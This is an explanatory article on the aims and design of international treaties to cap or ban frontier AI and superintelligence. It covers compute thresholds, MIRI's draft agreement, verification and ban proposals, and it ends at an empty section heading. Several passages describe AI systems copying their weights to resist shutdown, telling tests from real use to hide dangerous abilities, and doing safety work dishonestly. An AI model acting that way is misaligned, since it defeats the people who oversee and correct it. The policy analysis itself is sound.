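# Objectives of international agreements to limit AI

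## What an agreement to limit AI is, and what it could be for

In an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), or limitation agreement, states agree to cap, pause, slow or ban some part of AI development. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Some proposals concern superintelligence, a possible future AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Researchers and campaigners have drafted many such agreements since 2023, but no government has yet signed one.

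People want agreements to limit AI for different reasons. Some fear human extinction, while others fear engineered pandemics, a regime that AI makes impossible to remove, a war over who gets ahead in AI, or mass unemployment. The reason affects what a treaty needs to say, because a limit that guards against one of these harms may do little about another.

### How developers build a frontier model

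A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. They then combine it with other software and release it. Running the finished model, called inference, also requires chips every time somebody uses it.

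An AI model's capability depends on chips, data and algorithms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Most drafts put their limit on training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give the usual reasons in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of the proposals. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity known as a scaling law, and more capable models can pose more risk. Compute is also easier to police than data or algorithms because inspectors can find a large data centre, suppliers can withhold chips, and a developer can count operations. According to *Domestic frontier AI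 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the burden falls on few firms, since only a handful can afford frontier training runs, and then only once or twice a year.

Another reason to limit AI at the training stage is that the activity is still large and visible then. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the leading openly published models take up only about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone.

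In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, limits or checks would begin at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 exceeded these thresholds by factors of ten to 100,000. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but crossing it triggers extra duties rather than a prohibition.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as better algorithms reach a given capability with less compute. This algorithmic progress cuts the compute required about threefold a year, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), though Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a training run at a two-year-old cap can achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute when the cap was set. At the sixtyfold rate, the figure is 3,600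 times. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the cap. A cap also slows algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

Developers can also get more out of a model without a bigger training run, by letting it compute for longer before it answers or by training a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation). Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. A training cap therefore limits what the biggest spenders build next fairly well, but it is a poor measure of what a given model can do.

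### Caps, pauses, pacing and bans

A compute cap is a limit on the training compute that any one model may use. A pause stops some activity, such as all training runs above a certain size, on the understanding that it will resume. Pacing slows frontier development without stopping it, for example with a cap that rises a little every year. A ban forbids an activity or a kind of system, either permanently or until a stated condition is met.

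A cap differs from a pause because it lets AI development continue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that even a cap below what developers commonly use today would leave them free to improve their models through better data and algorithms. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, treats pauses and slowdowns as differing in degree. Both create an overhang, a stock of unused progress in chips and algorithms that builds up while the limit holds. When a short pause ends, capabilities can grow faster than they would have without it.

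### What the limit could be for

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. An example would be a system that copies its weights to servers around the world, acquires more computing power and adapts to each attempt to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND study of countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and thinks even those might fail. The most extreme outcome would be human extinction. One reason to worry in advance is that tests may not give warning. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, found it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities before release.

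Misuse is when someone uses an AI to cause harm. For example, a person might get a model's help in making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Making AI more obedient would not prevent this, because the AI is already doing what its user wants. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back.

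Concentration of power is the danger that AI gives one company, faction or state control that others can no longer check. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, worries about an authoritarian country using AI to secure permanent military and economic dominance.

The prospect of such dominance can also cause war between rivals. A government that believes its adversary is months from an unbeatable lead has a motive to strike the adversary's data centres first, and a conflict between nuclear powers could escalate. This could happen even if the AI never worked as hoped.

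Economic disruption, in which firms replace workers faster than those workers can find other jobs, is slower and more familiar. The *International AI Safety Report* found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Agreements to limit AI rarely aim to address this disruption. Scholefield and colleagues leave labour-market risks out of their review because the proposals they cover do not directly apply to those risks.

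Two other common aims, gaining time and keeping the option to act later, are instrumental. The value of gaining time depends on what people do with it. Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that the research needed to make AI safe takes time. That argument applies to other objectives only if people also use the time to pursue them, for example by building defences against pandemics or preparing workers for layoffs. Delay could also make misuse more likely, felipecalerof warns, because staying just short of a dangerous capability gives thieves longer to steal the models and the capability longer to spread.

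Keeping open the option to limit AI would require less of governments. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants them to retain the capacity to restrain AI if they come to think the risks are unacceptable. For now, they would track chips, keep chip production in a few places and develop ways to monitor data centres. AI development could continue in the meantime. Much the same monitoring could be used to slow, steer or halt AI, so states with different worries could build it together. The objection, which felipecalerof reports without endorsing, is that governments with this capacity will use it even where it is the wrong tool.

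### What an objective has to settle

Once the parties know what they are trying to prevent, they still have to decide what to limit, who must join, how strictly to verify compliance, how long the limits last and what ends them. The answers depend on the objective.

What an agreement should limit depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. For catastrophic risks, felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research, with a cap on individual training runs as a backstop, because such harms may arrive suddenly past some level of capability. For unemployment, the proposal is a tax on using AI that rises with the system's capability, because people lose jobs when employers adopt a model, not when a laboratory trains it. Neither can replace the other, because a training cap leaves employers free to adopt existing models, and a tax on use does nothing directly about a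 system that goes wrong inside the laboratory. An agreement to prevent misuse would have to address open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run or alter and nobody can recall once their parameters are published. For an agreement to prevent concentration of power, who controls the models matters more than their size.

Which countries need to take part depends on the goal. Barnett argues that restraint has to be global, because catastrophically dangerous AI from any country threatens all of them. The United States and China could form the core and bring in their allies. An agreement to avoid war may need only the countries likely to fight. A government that cares mainly about jobs can tax AI use at home without a treaty, up to the point where firms switch to open-weight models.

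Verification, how parties check on each other, depends on how much cheating the objective can tolerate. If one breakout (a party's secret or open advance past the limit) could end in extinction, the parties need to be almost certain that everyone is complying. This suggests keeping chips in large concentrations in monitored data centres, and probably using inspectors. Barnett accepts that such measures are less useful to governments content with much lower assurance. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere is doing secret algorithmic research would be frightening in itself, so a regime strict enough to prevent loss of control might worsen the concentration of power.

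How long the limits last and how they end also depend on the objective. A relaxation condition, once met, allows the parties to raise or end the limit. Progress in controlling AI systems would be a sensible condition for a treaty against loss of control but irrelevant to a treaty about jobs. Finke would postpone the choice of conditions by setting a five-year term during which a new organisation proposes them.

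### One treaty, several purposes

A single treaty can serve more than one objective, and arms control has long combined several. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out three aims that the Stimson Center calls canonical: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to limit the scope and violence of a war that happens anyway, and to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition.

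A single limit can partly serve each of these aims. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the displacement of warships and the caliber of their guns. Limits like these save both navies money, keep the guns smaller if war breaks out, and may calm the fear of falling behind that makes war more likely. Similarly, a verified cap on training compute could lower the risk of losing control of AI, save two rivals some of the money they would spend on racing, and give each less reason to fear that the other will suddenly become dominant.

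Schelling and Halperin started from the idea that even potential enemies have military interests in common. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls how odd this sounded in the late 1950s, when most people thought of disarmament as the opposite of defence policy. He also shows that the aims of arms control can conflict. If neither side can destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, but critics complained that this stability would make American threats to defend Western Europe less believable. The aims of an AI agreement could also conflict, since one enforced by a single dominant power may be good at preventing loss of control but bad at preventing domination.

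Common interest also depends on what each side believes. Carlsmith illustrates this with a race between two countries, A and B. Country A thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if A builds superintelligence first, 60% if B does, and 10% if neither rushes. Illustrative values for A are 1 for surviving in a world that A leads, 0.5 for surviving in one that B leads, 0.75 for surviving in a shared one, and 0 for extinction.

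- If B rushes, A gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by getting there first and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting B win, so A rushes.
- If B holds back, A gets 0.5 by rushing and 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 by holding back as well, so A holds back.

With these numbers, A wants to do whatever B does, and an agreement to go slow could hold because neither side gains by breaking it. If A does not believe in the extinction risk at all, rushing is worth 1 to A and mutual restraint 0.75, so A rushes whatever B does. Loss of control then gives A no reason to sign. Carlsmith adds that A might have other reasons, such as fear that a rival will try to gain military supremacy, that a great-power war will be fought to prevent this, or that terrorists will use biological weapons.

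### Whether the parties must agree on the reason

Finke thinks that parties who sign for different reasons will have trouble agreeing later on when to relax the limit. A good relaxation condition should show whether the parties have dealt with the risks that led them to sign, so they have to agree on the reason for the limit as well as on the limit itself. Finke's list of possible reasons includes autonomous AI, failures of deterrence, engineered pandemics and rising unemployment. A state that joined out of fear of pandemics may want the cap lifted once it trusts the safeguards against misuse, but those safeguards would not address the fears of a partner that joined because it was worried about losing control of AI.

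Some advocates of a treaty reply that this is too much to require so early, and that countries with a broad goal in common can start negotiating and work out the rules as they go, as they did with nuclear weapons. A partial test ban in 1963 was followed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and then by decades of further agreements on particular weapons and materials. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the most detailed drafts for AI, cites that precedent and says different agreements will probably cover its various parts.

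States that share a goal can still take decades to agree on a treaty. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed plans to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about the means, and it took more than twenty years to get a treaty against proliferation. A vague goal can also produce a weak treaty. When governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021, their hopes ranged from vaccine sharing to supply chains to animal health. The resulting treaty leaves each state in charge of its own health policy and commits it to little.

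Still, the advocates seem right that talks can begin with "Nobody builds superintelligence until we know it is safe." It is specific enough to negotiate over, and governments could agree to it for several of the reasons above. Finke's difficulty arises later, when governments have to define "safe" and one of them wants to raise the cap.

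## Preventing extinction: MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted an agreement to limit AI, aimed at preventing human extinction. Aaron Scher, Barnett and two colleagues released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. It contains fifteen treaty articles, each with a commentary, and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

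### Why extinction comes first

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The main fear is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The agreement puts this risk above others because people would probably survive a war or pandemic that AI made possible, but could not recover from extinction. Scher and colleagues think governments should halt development even if the chance of extinction is only 10%.

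However, humanity could survive a catastrophe and never recover from it. Scher and colleagues warn that an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of everyone else. Such a regime could be permanent. If extinction deserves special attention because it is irreversible, preventing permanent dictatorship should be a high priority too.

The ranking also depends on probabilities. A 10% chance of losing all eight billion people alive today means 800 million expected deaths, while a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills one person in ten means 80 million. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% would expect 8 million deaths from it and should worry more about the pandemic, unless they count the future generations that extinction would prevent. So the argument is strong for people who think the chance of extinction is at least a few percent and that a halt would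 remove most of that risk, but severity alone doesn't settle the matter for others.

The ranking of objectives makes no difference to much of the design, because if superintelligence is never built, it can't be misaligned or loyal to a dictator. The ranking matters where the objectives conflict. The draft gives two governments a veto over everyone's AI development, allows military strikes, and leaves existing models in use, including any that could help someone make a weapon. These terms are easier to accept for a government that already puts preventing extinction first.

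### Limits on training and chips

The draft sets three thresholds for training and one for hardware. The hardware threshold is measured in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip). MIRI's 2026 summary gives the same figures as the 2025 draft.

| Threshold | Rule above it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the training run and get approval | AI models of this size have so far seemed harmless |
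| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models older than the agreement | A tenth of the cap on new models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all, apart from special exemptions | A third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility | About $500,000 of chips in 2025, or a well-funded university lab's cluster |

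The cap is far below the compute used to train frontier models. As of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, and the largest runs that year probably used over 100 times the cap. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low figure to leave a margin for better algorithms.

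By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many have open weights, so governments can't stop people from using them. The 10²³ limit is meant to keep people from substantially improving them.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit all the training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The governing body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

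The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to slow secret training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, 16 chips perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

- Reaching 10²² FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.
- Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 times as long, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days to the reporting threshold and two years to the cap, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. On either set of assumptions, somebody with 16 chips could secretly do a run that they should have reported, but would need years to reach the cap. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, reaching the cap would take about 117 days with 100 hidden chips and about 12 days with 1,000.

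Governments would therefore have to find fairly small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, heat and power lines. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For those, the authorities would rely on sales records, interviews, informants and payments to owners who hand over their chips. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the sales records may not include these.

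The draft agreement gives states 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. An appendix has a slower timetable: clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and clusters of around 16 only in the second year. Each date is roughly when a cluster of that size could finish a 10²⁴ run. This order of priority is sensible, but the treaty's deadline is much tighter than the one MIRI expects governments to meet.

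New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Why a compute cap leads to limits on research

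Algorithmic progress weakens these limits. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer training at the cap can achieve after five years what would take 3⁵ × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, more than twice the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. If efficiency grows sixtyfold each year, the cap allows the equivalent of 60² × 10²⁴ = 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years.

The governing body could compensate by lowering the cap every month, by about 9% at the threefold rate or 29% at the sixtyfold rate. But a lower cap would not restrict hidden chips. In a year, 16 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, so they would need algorithms 500 times as efficient to match a 10²⁶ run. Algorithms would improve that much in a little under six years at the threefold rate, or in about eighteen months at the sixtyfold rate.

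The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about threefold to fourfold a year. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Averaging the same data differently gives sixteenfold. The author guesses that the rate for the next year will be about twentyfold, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 200-fold. The sixtyfold estimate may be too high, partly because developers of later models may have tuned them to the tests.

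Extrapolating past rates of efficiency gains may also overstate what people could do under a cap. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments indicating that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If such methods account for most progress, capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP would itself slow progress, and the cap would remain effective for longer than calculated.

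Still, a government trying to prevent extinction can't rely on the slow estimate being right. Scher and colleagues give two more reasons to restrict research. Progress can come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Somebody might also find a different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips. One reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in under five hours, so if that is right, no compute cap would prevent superintelligence. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months.

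The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training across scattered chips, or otherwise evade the thresholds;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the governing body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

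### Checking that nobody is doing the research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Checking is difficult partly because research often needs little hardware. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight is half the number that the draft lets people own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

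Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting secret research when somebody tried to use a new algorithm on a large scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones, so researchers have to test them with more compute. If they do so in a monitored data centre, inspectors can compare the training code with known methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research, even if nobody had found the laboratory it came from.

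Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer informants money and give their families asylum. The United States already pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Authorities could also interview researchers. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred of them may be critical to progress at the frontier. A government that recruited many of these people into a secret programme would have trouble hiding it.

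Organisations that had declared themselves could have an AI review their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability, although a model that recognised the test could hide those gains.

Most researchers would probably obey a ban. Scher guesses that it would reduce total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a drop would slow progress a great deal, but the remaining work could still matter because it would include the projects of any governments determined to cheat.

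Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and automating AI research makes it harder. A secret project today needs scarce experts as well as chips, but once AI can do the research, the project will need only chips and a copy of the right model. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The 2025 draft assumed that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors mainly had to distinguish running a model from training one. If that is no longer true, inspectors also have to check what the models are working on, which is much more intrusive.

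### Who decides and who enforces

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would act only by consensus. A technical body under it would keep the registers, monitor training and propose new thresholds. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

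An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The earlier version spread power more widely. A new international agency would have answered to a conference of all the member states, and a council of fifteen would have made most decisions by majority vote. The later draft relies more on the two leading AI powers and their intelligence services. That makes it easier for each power to trust what it learns about the other, but the remaining members have no vote on the rules that bind them.

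The consensus rule also weakens inspections. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously. Under the earlier version, a majority could have approved it. China and the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence in secret, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Both would still have their own spies and satellites, and each could treat the other's refusal as a warning.

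States would first answer a suspected violation with measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. These attacks would have to be proportionate, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could probably veto a finding against itself because the Council decides by consensus.

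The right to attack would extend to projects in countries that never signed. The text also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that would include people training models weaker than many already in everyday use. A low limit gives more warning of a real attempt, but also makes a country more likely to attack another over a harmless system.

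### States outside the agreement

MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and the countries that make chips and chip-making machines could enforce a halt without every country joining. This is its reply to the usual objection that cautious countries would stop while reckless ones carried on. The coalition would stop selling AI chips and the equipment to make them to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. It would also monitor its own data centres to prevent outsiders from training forbidden models there over the internet.

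Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. Those that stayed out could face sanctions and bans on importing their AI services. A scientist who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue banned research would risk arrest. Governments would also pay former AI developers to do safer research at home.

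This is a good answer for most countries, because few could replace the chip supply that the coalition controls. It fails if either the United States or China stays out. It is also less secure against a small state that already has chips and is willing to endure hardship to continue its programme. MIRI cites North Korea to show how the world can punish a defiant country, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The agreement has to be more effective than that, because MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

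MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage in compute. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate of twentyfold algorithmic progress a year, unless most of that progress depends on the researchers and data centres that the agreement would restrain.

### Restarting after a long pause

Another worry is that a long halt could leave an overhang of chips and better algorithms. The draft would reduce it by restricting research on both, and the Council could limit how many chips factories make each year. If the halt ended by agreement, the Council could raise the cap in small steps.

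A collapse of the halt would be harder to deal with, because the draft lets data centres keep running existing models, so the chips for a race would already be in place. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 days, before sanctions had much effect.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to intervene. They decided against it because they believe monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. A country that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The draft also mentions stronger safeguards that states could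 add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

### The missing exit plan

Critics also complain that the draft stops AI development without explaining how to reach safe superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the limits, such as years of success in alignment research, but leave the details open. A rival road map is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents as a positive vision rather than a forecast. Supporters of Plan A's approach want governments to take control of the race and then continue developing AI cautiously, using AI systems to help with safety research. They fear that a ban on AI research would slow alignment research too, because researchers learn from experimenting on capable models.

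Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble. An AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Even if the first such systems could do the work, people might have no good way to tell whether the systems were doing it honestly. The agreement's governing body could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits.

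The disagreement is about how much useful safety work people can get from AI before it becomes too dangerous to use. If they can get a lot, a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP gives up the best available tool. The halt gives up less, and the extra years matter more, if AI can help very little. The governing body could postpone part of this choice by allowing particular experiments on larger models, but these are exceptions under the current text, and a safety researcher might wait a long time for permission.

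### The burden on harmless research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they want the ban to be as narrow as possible. It would not affect most hobbyists, because they don't own $500,000 worth of chips and rarely train anything near 10²² FLOP. Companies could keep running existing models and developing specialised ones.

University researchers would notice the agreement more. A well-equipped laboratory could have to move its chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. It would need permission from two governments for a medium-sized training run, even if neither was its own. It could not use a new training method above 10²² FLOP until the governing body approved the method, which could delay medical models as well as chatbots. The draft's definition of AI may even cover spellcheckers and image recognition, a problem its authors acknowledge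 and would leave to later drafting.

Scher also warns that governments could use the verification methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. The risk is small for some methods, such as a secure channel for whistleblowers. It is much larger for monitoring software on researchers' computers, which a government could use to silence a critic while claiming to look for forbidden algorithms.

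## Banning superintelligence outright or until the public consents

MIRI's proposed halt would end once people could build superintelligence safely. Some campaigners and politicians want a ban that could last longer, because even a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers asked might leave everyone else without work or a say in how the world is run. They think the public should be able to refuse superintelligence even if scientists think it safe, or that governments should ban it permanently.

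Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, has written two of the best-known calls for a ban. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, offered governments a full treaty text, revised in 2025. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, made the case again in the magazine Persuasion. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is a one-sentence appeal for signatures. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) describes the bill in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

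| Text | What it would ban | What counts as superintelligence | When the ban could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | All AI above 10²⁴ FLOP, plus human-level AI and superintelligence of any size | AI that exceeds humans in most or all domains | An international agency could lift the cap on compelling evidence of safety |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not before scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
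| Miotti's essay | Developing superintelligence | AI vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions | No condition given |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Building or deploying superintelligence | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Never, unless Congress changes the law |

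Only the Statement makes public consent a condition, and only the bill is explicitly permanent.

### Miotti's treaty

The treaty works mainly through two compute thresholds. Article II would forbid anyone, civilian or military, to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use a system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers and users of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in under two days, so these rules could cover much university research.

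MIRI later chose the same cap, but Miotti's version is much harsher because it applies to models that already exist. Governments would have to take dozens of models away from the people and companies using them, and find copies of the open-weight ones on private computers.

Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they took, so it would cover a system that stayed under the cap because of better algorithms. Article VI lets a future agency lift the cap once it has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely, but no similar clause applies to the ban on human-level AI and superintelligence. Miotti presumably meant that ban to be temporary too, because the preamble says that superintelligence should wait until the international community is confident it can control the technology and has the necessary governance in place. The text does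 not require public consent.

The enforcement provisions are weak. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, rehearse stopping a dangerous training run, and report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. They would leave inspections and the agency itself to later negotiations.

The 2026 essay is more specific about how members could act against outsiders, listing export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti also argues for keeping a ban after a breakthrough in safety, because even if one scientist worked out how to control superintelligence, another company or country could rush ahead with an uncontrolled one. That is a good argument against lifting a ban as soon as somebody has a solution, but it doesn't show that the ban should be permanent.

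### Public consent as a condition

The Statement calls for a ban that lasts until both of its conditions are met. If every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it, the ban would continue. Some of the worries listed alongside the Statement, such as human economic obsolescence and loss of dignity, could remain even if the safety problem were solved.

More than 71,000 people have signed the open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and counted five Nobel laureates among them. The signatures show who is willing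 to support a ban publicly, but they are weak evidence of what most people think.

The organisers also polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

The poll's wording is a bigger problem than its sampling error. The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe with people who would never accept it, so it doesn't show how many would oppose even a safe one. It also doesn't show whether support would last if people had to give up new medicines or thought China was about to break the ban. The poll is decent evidence that Americans want developers to prove safety first, but weak evidence that they want a permanent ban.

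Public consent can work as a test separate from safety. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear power station, which never opened. That referendum had a defined electorate, a yes-or-no question and an official count. The Statement, by contrast, does not specify whose support would count, how large a majority is "strong", or whether people could later change their minds.

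Superintelligence would affect all eight billion people, and no election includes them all. A worldwide majority could overrule most countries, while requiring every country to agree would let one government block the rest. Governments that control the press could also manufacture support. AI companies, which would gain most from public consent, could spend heavily on persuading people.

Supporters can reply that the present arrangement is worse. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pursuing superintelligence without broad public consent, and Sen. Bernie Sanders, in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, objects to leaving humanity's future to a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs". Even an imperfect vote would give people more control than they have now. A treaty could, for example, require each member's legislature to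 approve any decision to lift the ban. That would be a crude measure of public opinion, especially in a dictatorship, but everybody would know whether the legislature had approved.

### The Sanders bill

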